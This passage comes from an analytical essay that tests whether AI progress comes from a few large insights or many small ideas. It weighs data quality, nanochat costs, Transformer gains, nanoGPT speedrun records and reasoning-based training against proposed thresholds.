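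Training on more text is already part of the growth in compute, so a scorer who also lists "more data" as a separate gain counts it twice. The data column should include only gains from better text at the same compute.

### What the measurements show

Most estimates of algorithmic progress reveal little about the effect of better data, because they are based on a model's loss on a fixed collection of text. Training on better text may greatly improve a model's answers to science questions while hardly changing how well it predicts that collection. To measure the effect of better data, researchers have to use tests of ability, which are noisier.

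Li and colleagues took this approach in DataComp-LM (2024), claiming that their baseline dataset gave a 10x gain in efficiency. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the older web datasets in the study were within 3x of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. They use 3x or less as their estimate for data, call it highly uncertain, and leave it out of their total for progress up to 2023. The 3x compares datasets that developers had already used, while the 10x is a claim by the makers of a new one.

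Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks the effect is much larger. He argues that forecasters should stop calling everything except compute "algorithmic progress" and should track data as a third term. His essay compares Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The two models have nearly the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a larger dataset aimed closely at the abilities people test. He also notes that the data firms Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion.

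Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. If developers choose training text to resemble the tests, part of the gain in his comparison is practice for those tests. He suspects that Llama 2 would answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody measures this. Anson Ho of Epoch AI agrees that data probably explains much of the progress, but he is not convinced that the numbers fit this explanation, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

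Computer vision has a precedent for a separate data column. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) divided progress on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, among compute, data and algorithms. They found that algorithms were about as important as compute, and that most of the algorithmic gains saved compute rather than data.

Millidge proposed training old and new language model designs on old and new data, using the same compute for each combination. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for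 AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer data gave a 12x gain and the newer recipes a 3.7x gain. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But their compute figures suggest a large overlap. The separate gains multiply to about 44x, while changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years (error range 11x to 20x).

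Data contributes more than the model recipes at this scale and on this test, whichever is credited first, but the size of its share depends on the order because their gains overlap. If data is credited first, it accounts for 92 percent of the 15x gain on a logarithmic scale. If it is credited last, it adds about 4x to what the recipes had already gained, or 52 percent. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 72 percent.

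Patel and Han expect data quality to count for less in larger models, because these can learn from mediocre text and need a great deal of it. Forethought's essay on scale-dependent ideas cites a similar finding about filtering. Patel and Han also think the main value of the newer recipes was to make huge training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't detect.

The choice of test may be just as important. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material may not help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile could well beat OpenWebText on a test of programming or legal knowledge.

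Most of the datasets compared are selections from the same scrape of the web, so most of the 12x seems to come from choosing text better. A rival could copy most of that gain from a description, so by that test it belongs to ideas about content. Whether it counts as a deep insight depends on how the scorer groups the datasets. The data gain averaged 1.51x a year, so a scorer who enters each year's dataset separately with a threshold of 3x would probably count few or none. A scorer who enters "select text by how much it helps" as one idea could count a single insight worth up to 12x. Further gains of this kind are limited because developers can only select from text that exists.

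### A worked case: nanochat

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggested a breakdown of that factor, basing the hardware part on compute per dollar rising 30 percent a year. The other parts are guesses that he says he did not check in detail.

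| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28 percent |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25 percent |
| Optimization for particular chips | 2.5x | 14 percent |
| Better data | 8x | 33 percent |

He attributed the largest part to data because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected set of educational pages, and that kind of knowledge raises scores on the tests.

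If only learning algorithms count as ideas, their share of the saving is 25 percent. Adding optimization raises it to about 40 percent, and adding data raises it to 72. The share nearly triples only because the definition of an idea changes, since the facts and Byrnes's guesses stay the same. FineWeb-Edu was made by automatically filtering web pages, so the copying test would count most of the 8x from data as ideas about content, which makes the higher share the better reading here. None of the four parts reaches 10x, and the 5x for learning algorithms combines many changes.

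Patel and Han's experiment gives a rough check, since it covers nearly the same years. Byrnes's guesses for data and learning algorithms multiply to 40x, close to the 44x implied by the gains Patel and Han measured separately. But when they changed both together, the gain was only 15x. If that figure applied to nanochat, a factor of about 2.7 would still need an explanation. It would be hard to attribute all of it to optimization, because Byrnes's guess for optimization would have to rise from 2.5x to nearly 7x, and one commenter pointed out that GPT-2's chips were already known for running close to full capacity. Some of the gap may come from the different tests, and some from chip rental prices, which may not have followed the 30 percent trend that Byrnes used for hardware.

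## Running the test on the record from 2012 to 2026

To get a fair result, a scorer has to write down every choice before looking at the gains and set thresholds that either side could miss. It makes sense to start with language-model pre-training, which has the most complete published figures, and to use choices like these.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2023, with a later extension to 2026 |
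| Outcome | Loss on text the model has not seen |
| Reference algorithm | An LSTM of the kind people used before 2017 |
| Compute level | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, typical of notable models in 2023 |
| Candidates | Published methods with a measured gain |
| Remainder | Any gap between the listed gains and an independent total counts as small ideas |
| "Few insights" wins | The ten largest ideas carry at least 80 percent of progress on a log scale |
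| "Many small ones" wins | The ten largest ideas carry less than 50 percent |

The number ten is Yudkowsky's 2011 guess of how many insights remained. The lower threshold is based on Hanson's view, which allows for some large ideas as long as they don't account for most of the progress. Neither of them named a percentage, so 80 and 50 are proposals, and a result in between leaves the question open. Giving Yudkowsky all ten ideas is generous, since his ten had to cover everything still needed to build an intelligence, and this record stops in 2023. Anyone who proposes thresholds now has already seen the main figures, so a result within a few points of a threshold deserves little confidence.

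Hypothetical records show that either side can win the test. If 3,360x of progress came from 45 ideas of about 1.2x each, the ten largest would account for 22 percent of it, and Hanson would clearly win. With the same total progress, Yudkowsky wins if the ten largest ideas average at least 1.9x, and Hanson wins if they average less than 1.5x.

The rule about the remainder is necessary because a list of ten or fewer ideas cannot fail the test. Gundlach and colleagues' total contains about seven ideas, so a count of the ten largest includes all of them and always reaches 100 percent.

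### Language models up to 2023

On a log scale, the early Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the 3,360x, the corrected balance between model size and text for 16 percent, and everything else for 12 percent. The base-10 logarithms are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, which add up to 3.53. The last part, 2.6x, is close to the product of mixture-of-experts (2x) and the four later refinements together (1.33x).

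The 2024 study's independent estimate of the total is 22,000x, about 6.5 times the 3,360x from the seven listed ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from data selection, better tokenizers, errors in their fitted exponents or a long tail of ideas they did not capture. The assumption most favorable to Hanson is that small ideas make up the whole gap. In that case the total has a logarithm of 4.34, the Transformer's share falls to 59 percent, and the seven listed ideas together account for 81 percent.

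Some of the unlisted ideas may belong among the ten largest. If each gives 1.2x, the size Amodei called frequent, the top ten are the Transformer (2.55), the corrected balance (0.57), mixture-of-experts (0.30) and seven unlisted ideas (0.08 each). Together they make up 3.97 of the 4.34 total, or 91 percent. The table repeats the calculation with other choices.

| Case | Total | Transformer | All listed ideas | Ten largest, if unlisted ideas give 1.2x each | Result |
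|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed ideas only | 3,360x | 72 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | Few, but could not fail |
| Gap consists of small ideas | 22,000x | 59 percent | 81 percent | 91 percent | Few |
| Same, with 51x for the Transformer | 22,000x | 39 percent | 62 percent | 72 percent | Open |
| Same, with 7.2x for the Transformer | 22,000x | 20 percent | 42 percent | 53 percent | Open |
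| Period starts after the Transformer | 62x | – | 55 percent | 84 percent | Few or open |

The 51x is the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues got when they narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent. Better tuning of the LSTM could narrow the gap by about as much, so this case is quite possible. The 7.2x is the 2024 study's own median for the Transformer. Epoch AI describes the Transformer as worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress and the corrected balance as worth 8 to 16 months, but warns that its model cannot reliably estimate single innovations. The model also ignores scale dependence, so the 7.2x is probably too low for 2023, although it shows how much depends on one number.

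Hanson wins none of these cases. He would win on the wider of the two ranges that Gundlach and colleagues report, where the total drops to 17x, the Transformer's contribution drops to about 1.8x, and the ten largest ideas account for 39 percent. But that range is less reliable, so it is a poor basis for a verdict.

Yudkowsky's best case depends largely on a single idea from 2017, the Transformer. The last row of the table counts only progress made after it. If the whole gap arose after that point, 62x of progress remains, and the listed ideas account for just over half of it. The result then depends on how large the unlisted ideas are, which nobody has measured.

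At very small compute, the Transformer has less of an advantage and the total shrinks to about 76x. On a log scale, the whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer accounts for 48 percent of that total, better datasets for 25 percent, mixture-of-experts for 16 percent and better tokenizers for 11 percent. The original Transformer, without the four refinements, accounts for 5.9x, or 41 percent. The shares for data, mixture-of-experts and tokenizers are based on uncertain figures from other papers.

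The original Transformer no longer accounts for a majority here, but together with better data and mixture-of-experts it accounts for 83 percent. This counts better data as one idea. If it is really many improvements, each too small to reach the top ten, the rest of the list accounts for 75 percent and the question stays open. The Transformer's share is even less certain. If the scorer uses figures from individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the original Transformer contributes only 2.2x, or 19 percent of a total of 57x, and better data becomes the largest single entry.

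A scorer may also want to include the growth of compute, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period. The base-10 logarithm of the total gain then rises from 3.5 to 10.5, and the Transformer's share falls to 24 percent, or 22 percent if ideas contributed 22,000x. Both shares use the Transformer's gain when it is added last, at 2023 compute. If it is added first, with its gain of 11x at 10^16 FLOPs, its share is about 10 percent.

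This version supports Hanson's claim that hardware deserves most of the credit, but it can't be used to count insights. All ideas together make up only 34 to 38 percent of the total, so "few insights" would fail even if a single idea accounted for all the algorithmic progress. The thresholds make sense only when the total consists entirely of ideas.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a useful check on the published studies because it includes small ideas too, while the studies list mostly ideas that became famous. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as they can. The contest began in May 2024 with a baseline of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup, according to METR (2026),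 an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems.

The contest measures training time, but FLOPs have fallen along with it. By the time training was 15 times faster, the training text had shrunk almost 14-fold, from 10 billion word fragments to 0.73 billion. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), a post by Hans Gundlach, estimates that factors other than the drop in FLOPs made training only about 1.1x faster over the whole contest. Gundlach used AI models to estimate each record's FLOPs, so the figure is approximate.

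Each entry in the *Modded-NanoGPT* log (Jordan, 2024) lists the changes behind the record. The gain from each record is the previous record's time divided by the new time. The table lists the ten largest gains among the first 21 records, with each one's share of the 31x gain on a log scale.

| Record | Change | New time (minutes) | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, normalised attention and two other changes | 15.2 | 1.47x | 11 percent |
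| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 31.4 | 1.43x | 10 percent |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a software tool for attention patterns | 5.03 | 1.43x | 10 percent |
| 9 | Extra skip connections, momentum warm-up, capped outputs | 8.2 | 1.32x | 8 percent |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26x | 7 percent |
| 6 | Muon's extra work spread across the chips | 13.1 | 1.16x | 4 percent |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12x | 3 percent |
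| 15 | New pattern of extra embeddings, code improvements | 3.95 | 1.12x | 3 percent |
| 8 | Separate word tables for input and output | 10.8 | 1.11x | 3 percent |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 12.0 | 1.09x | 3 percent |
| 10 others up to 21 | Various | 2.93 | 1.75x | 16 percent |
| 22 to 77 | Various | 1.43 | 2.05x | 21 percent |

The ten largest records account for 63 percent, so the result is open. It takes about twenty records to reach 80 percent, whereas two or three ideas come close to that in the published record up to 2023. A later record would have to gain more than 1.09x to displace one of the ten, which seems unlikely. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) estimates how many seconds each of 16 later changes saved. The largest accounted for about 4 of the 28 seconds saved in total, a gain of roughly 1.03x.

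Several records bundle separate changes. Record 5 has four, record 9 has three, and records 2 and 15 have two each. If the changes in each bundle contributed equally on a log scale, the ten largest changes account for about 46 percent, and Hanson wins narrowly. An equal split is the most favorable to him, because an uneven one would put a larger change into the top ten and raise that share. A scorer who instead merges the three Muon records into one idea of 1.63x gets 68 percent. Hanson does not win under that grouping, and Yudkowsky does not win under either.

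The problem is clearer in a second contest, where the model has 350 million parameters. The list of records reproduced in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT* starts with a baseline of 5.8 hours. The next record, in January 2025, took 29.3 minutes because Jordan had scaled up the recipe from the smaller contest. By April 2025 the time had fallen to 24.5 minutes. Counting by record, the January record accounts for 93 percent of the progress on a log scale, but it contained almost everything that contestants had found over about twenty records in the smaller contest.

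METR sorted the 77 records by how non-obvious the idea was, with help from an AI coding assistant. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting an existing software library or adapting a known method, gave about 21x of the 31x, leaving about 1.5x, or 11 percent on a log scale, for ideas METR rated as deep or as breakthroughs. METR cites Muon as a breakthrough, partly because developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. METR's definition of a breakthrough requires wide adoption, so the rating depends on hindsight. FlexAttention gained more than Muon's first version, but METR rates it as shallower because the contestant mainly switched to a tool someone else had built.

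METR also sorted the records by origin. Ideas that contestants imported from papers or software gave 6.7x, ideas they adapted gave 3.0x, and ideas they invented during the contest gave 1.6x. Imports dominated the early records, when contestants were catching up with published research, while a third of the later records were inventions. Some of the imported ideas may have been deep when researchers first published them, but a scorer who counts them again as 2024 progress gives them the wrong date.

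The speedrun is a weaker test of Yudkowsky's claim than it looks. Contestants start from a Transformer and may not change the training text, so the log leaves out the largest idea in the published record and possibly the second largest. The total improvement is also only 31x, so Yudkowsky wins if the ten largest ideas average at least 1.32x, and Hanson wins if they average less than 1.19x. The result is still either open or in Hanson's favour, which is good evidence that progress within one architecture consists mostly of small steps.

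Gains in the contest may also fail to carry over to larger models. Jordan concedes that some of the methods, such as capping the model's outputs, probably won't scale. But the 350-million-parameter recipe gained 11.9x in its first step, compared with 15x in the smaller contest at the time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger ones for the smaller model. Some of the ideas do work outside the contest, as Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy saying that many recent improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun.

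### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown estimated a total gain in algorithmic efficiency of 44x from 2012 to 2019 in another field, image classification. But neither their study nor the later one by Erdil and Besiroglu breaks progress down by idea, so neither can be used to judge whether a particular idea was a deep insight.

The 44x total still narrows the possibilities. Yudkowsky wins if the ten largest ideas average 1.35x, and Hanson wins only if they average less than 1.21x. A plausible guess for residual connections is 3x, which would be 29 percent of the total. The next nine ideas would then have to average less than 1.1x for Hanson to win. Image recognition is therefore probably either an open case or a win for Yudkowsky, but this depends on a guess about one idea.

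The starting point matters here too. Measuring from AlexNet excludes whatever AlexNet contributed, just as the speedrun's baseline excludes the Transformer. A record that begins right after a breakthrough tends to consist of refinements, so a scorer who starts there can make almost any field look incremental.

### Extending the count to 2026

Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning is the most important addition after 2023. Entering it at 10x raises the total from 22,000x to 220,000x. It then accounts for 19 percent of the log total, the Transformer's share falls to 48 percent, and the combined share of all listed ideas is 85 percent. Across the full range of estimates for reasoning, from 1x to 100x, this combined share stays between 81 and 87 percent.

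This looks like a stable win for Yudkowsky, but the test is now less able to show otherwise. The independent total of 22,000x stops in 2023, so it leaves out any gains from unlisted ideas in later years. The speedrun suggests that small-scale methods improve about 1.6x a year, so a rough correction for the three missing years adds about 4x. If all of that came from small ideas, the listed ideas would account for 76 percent, just short of the threshold.

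Other updates change the total but don't settle the question. Replacing the 2x for mixture-of-experts with the 7x measured by later studies multiplies the total by 3.5, but mixture-of-experts is already on the list. Muon gives perhaps 2x, according to a reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Transformer's gain also grows with compute. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year for three more years, the gain would be about 1,000x instead of 352x, based on the fitted curves.

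The 10x for reasoning is based on test scores, while the Transformer's 352x is based on loss. Multiplying them assumes that a compute gain measured by test scores is equivalent to one measured by loss, which nobody has shown.

Forethought gives two reasons why even a large experiment might not produce a clean figure. The main benefit of reinforcement learning is probably that it helps a model with problems unlike those it trained on, and nobody has publicly proposed a clear way to measure that. Reinforcement learning is also the last of many stages, so its effect depends on which text the developers chose, how they pre-trained the model and what training came in between. An experimenter would have to vary all of these to isolate its contribution. Experiments on small models could also make the idea look worthless, since the training needs some correct answers to reward and small models may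 produce too few.

### How the test can fail

Companies that train the largest models do not publish everything they learn. The remainder rule can detect an unpublished method only if the company still reports the model's loss, size and amount of training text, all of which the 2024 study needed. Otherwise the method is missing from both the list and the total.

Methods missing from the public record could push the result either way. Amodei's rough description of his industry's discoveries would fit a company that had found thirty ideas of 1.2x and five of 2x. The ten largest would then account for 49 percent of the total, which narrowly favors Hanson. Amodei's description would also fit a company that had found one or three ideas of 10x in addition to these. The share would then be 58 or 68 percent, respectively, and either figure leaves the question open. Without the companies' own lists,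 a scorer can test only the public part of the record.

Public lists also miss small ideas, because researchers rarely run careful experiments on a change that saves a few percent. One reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counted more than 40 innovations in the field, compared with the six that Gundlach and colleagues had tested, though many on its list date from after 2023. If 35 untested ideas each gave 1.1x and their gains multiplied fully, they would together give 28x, and the ideas behind the 3,360x would account for 71 percent of the larger total on a log scale. If they overlapped as much as the four refinements in the Retro Transformer did, they would give only about 2x, and the original list would account for 92 percent.

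The published list may be incomplete for recent years. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares two estimates of progress from 2019 to 2023, after the Transformer had arrived. Gundlach's experiments account for 2.85x, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77x. He suspects that speedrun gains don't fully scale and that contestants tuned their programs to the contest, but he also thinks his list probably lacks some innovations. The 6.77x assumes a steady rate across years that the contest did not cover, so it is only weak evidence of how much is missing.

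Even the speedrun record includes only ideas that worked, as METR notes. Leaving out the failed attempts does not change the log shares, but it means readers can't tell how many ideas people had to try.

Finally, loss is a poor proxy for ability. It doesn't reflect the gains from instruction tuning, and it can't fairly compare models that split text into tokens differently. The speedrun's rules therefore forbid changing the tokenizer. In January 2025, a run with a changed tokenizer finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but it did not count. Rules like this keep the comparison fair but exclude some real ideas.

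Jordan's project also includes a comparison between loss and a test of ability. He scaled the October 2024 version of the recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The run cost $233, while Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. In the original contest, measured by loss on the small model, the same version was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. So roughly 70 percent of the gain, on a log scale, carried over when both the model size and the measure changed. A scorer can't tell from this comparison which change accounts for the rest.
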